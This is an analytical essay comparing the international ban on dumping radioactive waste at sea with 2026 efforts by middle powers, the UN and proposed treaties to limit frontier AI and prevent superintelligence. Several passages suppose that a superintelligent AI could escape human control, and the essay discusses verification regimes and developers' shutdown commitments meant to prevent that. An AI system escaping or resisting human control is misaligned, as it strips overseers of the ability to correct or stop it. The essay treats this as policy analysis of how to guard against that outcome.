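The report may still have had an effect. The 1983 text asked for a pause until the experts reported, while the 1985 text had no end date, so a government could support one and not the other without changing its mind about the risk. Some governments may also have listened to the scientists. Three of the panel's leading members came from or worked in Argentina, Canada and Sweden. Argentina moved from yes to abstention and Canada from yes to no, although Sweden stayed with the majority. Three countries are too few to prove that the scientists influenced the votes, and Canada changed its vote back within months.

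Every review found that the risk to individuals was very small, but the experts did not agree on the total harm or the effects on seabed life. Ringius writes of an "absence of a scientific consensus" on the risks, and a defender of the theory could say that it never applied here because the experts disagreed. But the panel had less agreement on policy than on the size of the risk. It declined to recommend for or against changing the treaty, so governments had no clear advice on that question.

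Many governments also weren't uncertain in the way the theory assumes. Nauru could judge without scientific advice whether it would benefit from Japan dumping drums of radioactive waste at sea. In Denmark, the officials who wrote the policy did not consult the country's radiation scientists, so the expert network had little chance to influence them.

The marine officials who favoured precaution drew their authority from environmental policy, not from a shared body of research on radiation. Treating them as a rival epistemic community might save the theory, but if every group of like-minded officials counts as one, it is hard to imagine a treaty that would count against the theory.

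The parties still relied on the experts for many other questions. They asked the IAEA to define high-level waste and to work out the level below which radioactivity was too low to regulate. But they were much less willing to let experts decide whether anyone should dump at all.

### What each state had to lose

States' interests explain more of the votes. States that were not dumping radioactive waste at sea gave up nothing by supporting a suspension, while those that were gave up a cheap way to dispose of it unless they had somewhere on land to put it. In 1983, 17 of the 19 states in favour had never dumped radioactive waste at sea, as far as anyone knows, and the other two had stopped.

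The table shows the states whose votes changed, along with Switzerland, Belgium and the Soviet Union. Nobody voted against the ban in 1993, and only Belgium, Britain, China, France and Russia abstained. Any other party must therefore have voted for it or taken no part, shown in the table as "for or absent".

| State | 1983 | 1985 | 1993 | Likeliest reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Against | Against | For | Interests: the Navy had given up sea disposal, and Russia was dumping |
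| Japan | Against | Abstained | For | Pressure from the Pacific, then a disposal centre on land and the Russian release |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Abstained | Interests: a regional promise already ruled out Atlantic dumping before 2008 |
| France | Abstained | Against | Abstained | Interests: it wanted sea disposal back in 1985, but had made the same promise by 1993 |
| Netherlands | Against | For | For or absent | Public protest, followed by work on land disposal |
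| West Germany, later Germany | Abstained | For | For or absent | Interests: it was developing land disposal |
| Canada | For | Against | For or absent | Objections to parts of the 1985 text |
| Brazil | Abstained | For | For or absent | Unclear, though it said the experts' report supported its fears |
| Argentina and Portugal | For | Abstained | For or absent | Unclear |
| Switzerland | Against | Against | For or absent | Unclear: it had little left to dump by 1985 |
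| Belgium | Not in the roll call | Abstained | Abstained | Interests: it was still keeping the option open in 1985 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Interests: it was dumping, first in secret and then openly |

Most of the changes by states that had dumped waste fit their interests. The main exceptions are the Netherlands, which stopped before its land disposal was ready, and Switzerland, which had planned to stop in 1984 but still opposed the suspension a year later. Swiss officials may have believed what they said about the science. Interests do not explain why Argentina, Canada and Portugal withdrew their support, since they had no dumping to protect.

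The bigger gap in the explanation based on states' interests is the timing. Most states that did not dump waste had as little to lose in the 1970s as in 1983, and those far from any dump site also had little to gain. A government with nothing at stake may need only a small reason to vote yes, but it does need one, and it has to send someone to London. The protesters, the two Pacific governments and the Spanish diplomats gave such governments that reason. The eight new supporters in 1985 fit this well, since their interests predict how they would vote if they came but don't explain why they came.

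The campaigns also gave the states that dumped waste their own reasons to stop. Dutch officials still thought dumping was safe when they suspended it, but it had become a political liability. Japan risked losing access to fishing grounds. These state interests would have been weaker or absent without the protests. The article's conclusion that Greenpeace acted independently of state interests therefore seems too strong, even if Greenpeace had a large effect on those interests.

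Interests also help explain why Britain and France did not opt out of the ban. The Independent pointed out at the time that opting out would make Britain unpopular for no immediate gain, since the regional agreement already prevented it from dumping. The newspaper added that Britain had been telling Japan to stop whaling, and would find this harder to argue at the International Whaling Commission if it rejected international agreements that did not suit it.

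Ringius thinks the case contradicts theories based on power, which predict that a treaty changes only when the power or interests of the dominant states change. He notes that Britain, France, Japan and the United States all strongly opposed the change. His argument works well for the suspension, a non-binding request that the majority passed in 1983 and extended in 1985 without the support of any of the four. It is weaker for the binding ban, because by November 1993 most of the four had little reason to resist. Japan and the United States had changed sides, and Britain and France had promised not to dump in the Atlantic for 15 years.

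### The two-thirds rule

If the decisions had required consensus rather than a majority, Britain alone could have blocked the suspension in 1983 and again in 1985.

A binding amendment was harder to pass than a resolution, partly because of how abstentions count. Article XV requires a two-thirds majority "of those present". The United Nations Charter, by contrast, requires two thirds of the members "present and voting" for important decisions of the General Assembly, and the Assembly does not count a state that abstains as voting. The London Convention's text has no such words, so an abstaining delegation is still in the total. If Y states vote yes, N vote no and A abstain, an amendment passes when

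Y ≥ ⅔ (Y + N + A)

which is the same as

Y ≥ 2 (N + A)

A government could therefore help defeat an amendment by attending and abstaining, because each abstention, like each no vote, took two yes votes to offset.

The 1983 and 1985 votes were on resolutions, which needed only a simple majority. The table shows whether the resolutions would have passed as amendments if no other countries had been present.

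| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour | Yes votes needed for an amendment | Share in favour without abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1983 | 19 | 6 | 5 | 63.3% of 30 | 20 | 76.0% of 25 |
| 1985 | 25 | 6 | 7 | 65.8% of 38 | 26 | 80.6% of 31 |
| 1993 | 37 | 0 | 5 | 88.1% of 42 | 28 | 100% of 37 |

Both resolutions would have been one vote short if they had needed two thirds of the delegations present, including those that abstained. In 1985, the 25 votes in favor would have been enough if one abstaining delegation had left the room, because two thirds of 37 is 24.7. The 1983 resolution would have been three votes short if all 32 delegations at the meeting were in the room.

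Without abstentions, each coalition had well over two thirds of the votes, but the same governments might not have voted for a ban. In 1983 the parties were about equally divided on a total ban, by Branch's account, and some governments voted for Spain's pause because it was only a pause. The 1985 resolution asked for more studies, so a government could support it without having decided that dumping should end for good.

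The best earlier chance for a ban was probably in 1986. Canada had changed its vote to yes by then, which would have raised the 1985 count to 26 out of 38, exactly enough for an amendment. But all 26 governments would have had to support a ban, and the sponsors would have gained little by winning. Britain, France, Switzerland and the United States had just voted against an open-ended suspension and could have opted out of the ban, which would then have applied mostly to states that didn't dump.

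Seeking an amendment was also risky for the opponents of dumping. If it failed, the suspension could have looked weaker, and a state that opted out would have put its refusal on record. As far as the parties knew, no ships were dumping, so the opponents lost very little by waiting. The voting rules help explain why the parties chose a suspension first and a ban later, but not why so many governments wanted either one.

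### Was it the science that lost?

The parties refused to let dumping continue, although the NEA's reviewers thought it safe at up to ten times the earlier rate. They rejected a rule for using the dose estimates, under which a state could dump unless somebody showed that it did significant harm. They never rejected the estimates themselves, and IGPRAD did not overturn them.

Opponents had reasons to reject this rule that did not depend on the size of the dose. Denmark argued that the harm would spread across the world while only a few countries benefited. The four states that dumped in 1982 had about 87 million people, less than 2% of the world's population. If the harm fell evenly on everyone, only about 19 of the 1,000 cases that the Expanded Panel expected from past dumping would occur in those countries.

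Most of those 19 people would also be born long after the power stations closed. Somebody who lives for 70 years is alive for less than 1% of the panel's 10,000 years. If the harm were also spread evenly over time, the expected number of cases among people alive in the dumping countries in 1982 would be around 0.1. The harm would really be less even, since people who eat more seafood from the affected water would receive more radiation. But almost all of it would still fall on people who had no say in the dumping and got nothing from it.

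Denmark's argument that dumping shares risk unfairly is stronger when the dumping state has a reasonable alternative at home. A risk can be unfairly shared and still be tiny, and power stations, factories and cars in every rich country, including Denmark, put small risks on foreigners and future generations. A rule against doing this at all would stop most industry. But a government that can bury its waste and instead drops it in the ocean to save money keeps the savings while exposing other countries to some of the risk. By 1985 several states were developing land disposal, though Japan could say with some justification that it had fewer places to put its waste.

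The Pacific islanders cared at least as much about consent. They thought Japan should not put its waste near them without asking, however safe it was. This is an ordinary moral view, since most people would object if a neighbour buried rubbish in their garden, even if a surveyor had certified it as harmless. But if every affected state had to agree, any one of them could veto almost anything that reached the ocean, and nobody can ask the people who will live thousands of years from now.

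A vote among governments is a rougher way to get consent. It left out Guam and the Northern Marianas, which could not join the treaty, and it allowed a decision that some parties opposed. It was still an improvement on the permit system, under which Britain did not need any other country's agreement.

Other governments stressed that dumping is irreversible. Operators can dig up waste on land, but nobody has a practical way to collect drums from a depth of more than 4,000 metres, let alone recover what has leaked. This matters if the estimates turn out to be wrong. In 1990, for example, the ICRP raised its estimate of the cancer risk from radiation fourfold. A country with its drums in a store could take the higher estimate into account when deciding what to do with them.

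Irreversibility is a good reason to wait while researchers study a practice, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a permanent ban. Quadrupling a very small risk would not have persuaded many governments to retrieve their drums, even if they could have. States dumped waste one load at a time, so they could have continued for a few years and stopped if the evidence got worse. Keeping waste on land also has dangers, as Russia's decaying tankers showed.

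Greenpeace said that scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter, and it was right. If scientists estimate that each year of dumping will cause 100 cases of death or severe harm over 10,000 years, a government still has to decide whether 100 is too many. To do that, it has to weigh the harm against the benefits and take a view on who should bear the harm. The British position also depended on such a judgement, because the dose limits that dumping would have met reflect a view of how much risk is acceptable.

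But the opponents also disputed the size of the risk. Kiribati and Nauru submitted a paper claiming that official estimates were too low, and in 1985 several governments said the experts' report supported their fears. People in Galicia had every right to oppose the dumping, but the reviews gave them little reason to fear for their own health. If a campaign gains support because people think a practice is more dangerous than it is, its leaders can't easily say afterwards that the size of the danger didn't matter.

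### What the treaty asked for

France, Britain and the United States replied that the treaty required scientific grounds for a ban. They had joined on the understanding that the parties would base amendments to the annexes on scientific or technical considerations, and the experts had not found such grounds.

Such a condition makes sense because a majority that doesn't engage in an activity loses nothing by banning it, and so has little incentive to ask whether the ban is worth what others lose. If the majority has to give scientific reasons, it can't simply prohibit whatever it dislikes. The 1983 roll call shows that this problem was real for the states that dumped waste.

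The condition did not apply to the suspension, though, because neither resolution amended the annexes. The opponents could also find support in Article I of the treaty, which the parties cited in 1985, according to IMO's *Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea*. It committed them to take all practicable steps to prevent pollution by waste "liable" to create hazards to human health or harm marine life, and waste can be liable to do harm before anyone has proved that it does.

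Article I also covers waste that is liable "to damage amenities or to interfere with other legitimate uses of the sea". Fishing is a legitimate use, and Spanish fish sales had fallen after past dumping. The 1985 resolution was therefore well within the treaty's purposes, although Article I has no rule for how much weight to give a loss caused by mistaken fear.

The ban is a harder case because Article XV's requirement of a scientific basis did apply to it, and a general statement of purpose can't override a specific rule on amendments. The ban failed that requirement if a scientific basis means a finding that dumping is worse than the alternatives. It easily met the requirement if the parties only had to consider the evidence and respond to a harm that scientists think possible, but so would a ban on dumping almost anything, because nearly every kind of waste might do some harm.

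Neither reading works well. The looser one gives the practising states hardly any protection, and the stricter one leaves the decision to experts who had said it could involve value judgements.

Britain and the United States did not always follow their own principle. According to Hansard, when an MP asked why Britain had voted against the suspension in 1983, the minister first said that it went against government policy and then mentioned the spirit of the agreement. Ten years later, the United States supported the ban without saying that the scientific evidence had changed.

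Ringius asks whether the ban was good policy, given the lack of evidence that dumping had harmed people or the environment. The answer depends on where the waste went instead. If a repository on land does less harm at a reasonable cost, the parties were right to ban dumping even though its risk was small. If the repository exposes workers and nearby families to more radiation than dumping would have exposed anyone to, the ban has moved a risk from people elsewhere to the dumping states' own citizens and made it larger for some of them. Denmark could still have called that fairer, because those citizens had used the nuclear electricity.

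## What limits on frontier AI have states that do not build it sought?

Opponents of dumping could work through a treaty that already covered the practice and gave every party a vote, but governments that want limits on frontier AI have no such treaty. Between September and November 2026, groups of these governments signed two declarations, and the UN Secretary-General asked for a global framework within a year. These texts concern testing, oversight and accident reporting, and none limits how capable a model may be. Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would.

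### What middle powers require at home

In the AI debate, a middle power is a state with economic or diplomatic weight that does not build frontier AI. It can regulate how companies sell and use a model within its borders, but it usually has no authority over the company that trains the model.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of nineteen countries and the European Union for rules on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act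 on what they found.

The prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover how people use an AI system as what the system can do. A government with a rule on use can punish a person who misuses a model, but only after the misuse.

It is unclear how far the EU's rules reach beyond Europe. Schwab and colleagues cite the argument that a developer can give European customers extra documents and sell the same model everywhere. They also cite the reply that the EU's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for Europe would cost more than following the rules worldwide.

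### The September call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories included Spain, Ireland and four of the five Nordic states, all of which had voted in 1983 to suspend dumping.

The signed statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

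The last request comes closest to a limit, but crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting. The signers also did not say who would make the testing mandatory or what should happen to a model that failed.

By the next day, 21 countries had backed the statement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

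### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video, and some of them signed a French text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and seven smaller firms). A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

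Five governments signed both in September and in Paris. Germany, Spain and Australia signed only in September. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign in Paris, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

The signers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish non-sensitive results, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to keep the means to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. That promise is more specific than anything in the September call, but developers did not agree on when they would have to shut a model down.

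Many of the other promises are conditional. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards, but only those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important national authority is the American government, which did not sign.

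The declaration sets no deadlines, and its signers named no level of risk at which a company would have to stop. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

### The United Nations

The UN has two bodies working on AI. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice. The Global Dialogue is the nearest thing in AI to the Consultative Meeting, because small states take part on the same footing as large ones, but its members have no treaty to amend.

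During the UN General Assembly's main week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI came to the UN that week to ask for regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said people could lose control of the future to it (Jamaica Gleaner, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

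By then, some people in the industry were calling for a pause. Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

On 23 November Guterres and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the close he urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news service reported only that he had asked states to begin discussions on a framework (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

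A year would be very fast for a treaty. The London Convention took almost three years to come into force after governments adopted it. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold governments to the date.

The UN chief suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. Depending on what governments include, such baselines could restrict what companies do or only require them to complete paperwork.

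The Bridgetown participants wanted more AI as well as safer AI. In their Call to Action, they urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. They also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

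### Washington and Beijing

The American government prefers to leave most oversight of AI to companies. In September, President Donald Trump brought together several executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The United States has been more active in organising other countries around its own supply chain. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative covering minerals, chips, computing and models, which had 24 signatories by September, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter that Reuters obtained in August. In the draft, officials tell other governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether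 the letter would be sent. If that became policy, a government might have to choose between American supplies and a coalition to limit American companies.

China launched its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed both Pax Silica and the September call, so at least one government does not yet see a need to choose among them.

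China evidently does not object to international bodies for AI, but it may object to inspection. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March paper from the London institute Chatham House, that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to its training processes or to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They also thought the United States had no incentive to accept an international agreement, since it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes. These are outside analysts' judgements, and neither government has tested them by negotiating a detailed text.

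### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

In late 2025 a group of researchers proposed a way for middle powers to act first to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They argue that a middle power cannot win a race to build ASI or stop one alone, so it can only ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence. They call this the "Vassal's Wager". Such an alliance would not protect the middle power if nobody could control the winner's ASI, so the researchers conclude that most middle powers should join forces to stop anyone from building it.

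Members would accept a system for verifying that nobody is developing ASI. The paper cites existing drafts for this system and adds a plan for pushing other countries to join.

Under the first part of the plan, members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The plan cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents, since both restrict trade in dangerous materials with countries outside them.

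The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could show that it was willing to join, but would not have to enter a trade dispute that the group was too weak to win. After that, each new member would make staying out more expensive. Eventually one superpower might see that it could damage its rival by joining, and the rival would face isolation unless it joined too.

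The population threshold looks harder to reach than the output threshold. The 20 countries on the first list for the September call have roughly 6% of the world's people and 15% of its output. With the rest of the EU, they would pass the output threshold but still have less than a tenth of the world's people. In practice the coalition would need India or several other very large developing countries, and those governments might care more about getting AI than about stopping it.

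The second part is deterrence. Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on the penalty for crossing each one. As a country's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act at once so that the target could not concentrate its retaliation on one of them.

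In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The researchers justify this by arguing that the first country to fully automate AI research could gain a permanent lead, whereas two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely.

This clause is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty among the members could not change that for non-members. The most likely targets also have nuclear weapons, so the threat might not be credible, and carrying it out could cause the catastrophe the coalition wanted to avoid.

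A critic pointed out a different problem with the trade measures, which is that the United States could press members one by one and make it attractive for them to leave early. One of the proposal's defenders accepted this and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors, but also said that the plan ultimately requires middle powers to be deeply convinced of the danger. The plan also has to start early, because the researchers think a superpower that believed ASI was close might accept almost any economic cost to reach it.

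### Starting from the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a draft treaty with the same goal in November 2025. The middle-power proposal lists MIRI's draft as one possible source for its verification rules, so the two plans could lead to much the same regime, though they differ on who has to act first.

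*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts with the United States and China, where companies develop most frontier AI. It estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and no others did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

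The draft would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and California's law on frontier models applies only above 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations.

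Inspectors could check this because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would locate existing chips, track new production and keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. That is harder to check because researchers can work on an idea without a data centre, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

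| | Middle-power proposal | MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts | States with 20% of world output and 20% of population | The United States and China |
| Who decides | Members apply penalties they agreed in advance | An Executive Council, at first only the two superpowers |
| How others come in | Trade restrictions make it costly to stay out | Superpower influence, access to AI infrastructure, sanctions if necessary |
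| Last resort | Economic isolation and a claim of self-defence | Action to disrupt ASI development |

A middle power would have little say under the MIRI draft unless the council admitted it. Scher and colleagues defend the council's small size by arguing that fewer governments can change the rules faster. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for the treaty did not exist.

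Some critics object that any country outside the agreement could carry on. MIRI replies that a coalition can succeed without every country, as long as it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This supports the middle-power proposal a little, because the United States does not control the whole chip supply chain. American chip companies need equipment, materials and memory from European, Japanese and South Korean companies.

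### Two kinds of doubt

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments will not agree on preventive rules. The United States does not need other countries' help to regulate its own companies, and both superpowers guard their models too closely to let inspectors in. Middle powers, he writes, care less and know less about AI than the governments they want to restrain, and those governments may suspect them of trying to catch up. Negotiations are also slow, and governments change their minds about what AI is for during the talks.

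His view of how much middle powers care looks out of date now that 135 leaders have raised AI at the UN. His point about leverage has held up better, since the September and Paris signers set no consequences for states that stayed away.

Leicht's 2026 work goes further. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, he thinks that middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier developers through domestic law were always marginal and are now counterproductive. These countries bear much of the disruption from AI and get few of its gains, and he wants them to concentrate on how people use models. The survey of the twenty jurisdictions partly supports him, because so few of their rules bind a developer, but this could also mean that most of them have hardly tried. Schwab and colleagues argue that these governments can close gaps in their own laws before there is any international agreement on which capabilities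 to ban.

Campaigners for a ban dispute Leicht's account of what governments want. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If the American and Chinese governments believed that ASI would probably do so, each would have a strong reason to stop, provided it could check on the other. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous ASI is and partly about whether leaders will believe in the danger before they see it.

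Leicht expects them to act afterwards, in response to a cyberattack, a pathogen or an arms race that has become too expensive. Wilkinson and colleagues also think a crisis may be the only way to break the deadlock. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis to new rules for banks. Governments could prepare by drafting short treaties with agreed red lines, giving their AI safety institutes emergency powers, and setting up private channels between rivals.

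This preparation would be useful under almost any view of the risk. Waiting for the crisis is much riskier. After a bank or reactor fails badly, governments can still write better rules, but Scher and colleagues fear that a loss of control over ASI would be permanent. A smaller accident might come first and frighten governments enough to act, but nobody can ensure that it will.

### Bargaining for access

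Other writers argue that middle powers should use their influence to get a better deal from AI instead of stopping it. Brookings reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A European hospital or power grid that relied on one of those models could have lost access overnight.

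Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their money, data and public purchasing to build AI for industry and critical services, where they are strong. It advises against using their hold on chip equipment as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The middle-power proposal depends on such threats.

Forethought, a research group, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and leave middle powers far behind. It suggests that democracies such as Britain and Japan could drive a harder bargain by asking for a share of the benefits in return for the help the United States needs to beat China.

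This comes close to the Vassal's Wager, and the deal's value depends on the superpower keeping its promise once it no longer needs its allies. It could also speed up the race. Somebody who thinks ASI will probably be safe may accept that in return for influence, but a larger share of the benefits is worth very little to somebody who expects ASI to escape control.

Governments can follow more than one course. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American project to build AI data centres, and Chatham House describes it as having aligned itself from a position of strength. The country also signed the September call. But a state that depends on American chips has more to lose by joining sanctions against American companies.

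### The precedents they chose

None of these writers appears to have used the ban on dumping radioactive waste as a precedent for AI. Besides nuclear and chemical weapons, Chernobyl and the banks, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. Great powers led or accepted nearly all of those agreements, but the first vote on dumping passed although the United States, Britain and Japan opposed it.

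## Would the conditions that worked for ocean dumping hold for frontier AI?

Governments that want limits on frontier AI have no equivalent of the London Convention, and they would struggle to create one. The United States and China have little reason to join a treaty in which a majority could outvote them, because they can foresee that the majority would use it to limit frontier AI.

Without a treaty, opponents of frontier AI could probably still win a request for a halt, as in 1983, but not a binding ban, as in 1993. The UN General Assembly also gives every state one vote, and a majority there could ask governments to suspend the largest training runs. Like the 1983 resolution that Britain voted against, this request would not be binding. However, the Assembly has no equivalent of Article XV, under which an amendment bound every party that did not opt out.

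### Two countries and a short lead

In 1982 four countries were openly dumping radioactive waste at sea and a fifth planned to. Even fewer countries build frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind.

Computing power is similarly concentrated. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. But China has more developers.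 Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and dozens of Chinese challengers.

A limit would therefore need only two governments to start with. But the states that dumped waste were not competing with each other, so Belgium lost nothing when Britain dumped less. If the United States stopped training frontier models, Chinese companies could overtake American ones.

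How soon they could do so depends on the American lead, which estimates put at anywhere from almost nothing to eight months. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's yearly AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of about two months.

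Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American model, GPT-5.5, on mathematics competitions, where both scored above 95%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, so that developers can't prepare for it, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. CAISI combines its tests into a scale on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, which makes its odds

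3^(460/200) ≈ 12

times as good. CAISI belongs to a government that might like to report a large lead, but it committed itself to its set of tests before it had the results.

A more recent comparison covers open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the weights. On 3 December 2026 the best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that an American model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. This measure excludes unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter.

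If the lead is between two and eight months, neither country could stop alone for a year without a serious risk of falling behind. Open-weight models add another problem, because governments cannot recall a model that people have already copied. A later agreement would leave those copies in place, as the 1993 ban left the drums on the seabed.

### What a limit would cost

Sea disposal was cheap, but it was worth little to the states that used it. The US Navy expected to save roughly $100 million by disposing of its old submarines at sea, and gave up the option anyway. By contrast, the AI Index puts investment in AI at $581.7 billion, including $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026).

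The ozone treaty is a closer comparison to frontier AI than the dumping ban is, because it restricted a profitable industry. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's draft treaty, Scher (2025) puts the market for ozone-destroying CFCs at about $10 billion when governments agreed to limit them, compared with $4 trillion for the shares of the chip designer Nvidia alone. Share value isn't directly comparable to annual sales, and Scher guesses that the AI industry is around 30 times larger than the CFC industry was.

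Companies also have more money at stake each year. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Rising costs could make some companies welcome a slowdown, provided their rivals slowed too, but a company that has already paid for data centres will want to use them.

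Governments also see AI as a source of power. Forethought expects superintelligence to greatly increase American military strength, whereas no British minister claimed that dumping waste at sea made the country safer. A limit on AI would affect the United States and China differently. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so China has less current income to lose. But if both countries froze their models at their current capabilities, China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States.

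Of all the conditions, low value is the one that frontier AI most clearly fails.

### Carrying on without new models

Britain could stop dumping without closing any power stations because it could store the drums instead. The nearest equivalent for AI is to stop training larger models but keep using existing ones. Scher thinks a treaty could allow this continued use, along with small experiments, as long as nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. A hospital that relied on an existing model would see no immediate change when the treaty took effect.

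This is a better substitute than it may seem, but it suits the users of AI more than the developers. Investors have paid for data centres because they expect better models. Storing a drum of waste for a few years also adds little to the cost of disposing of it, whereas a company with an ageing model loses customers to developers outside the agreement.

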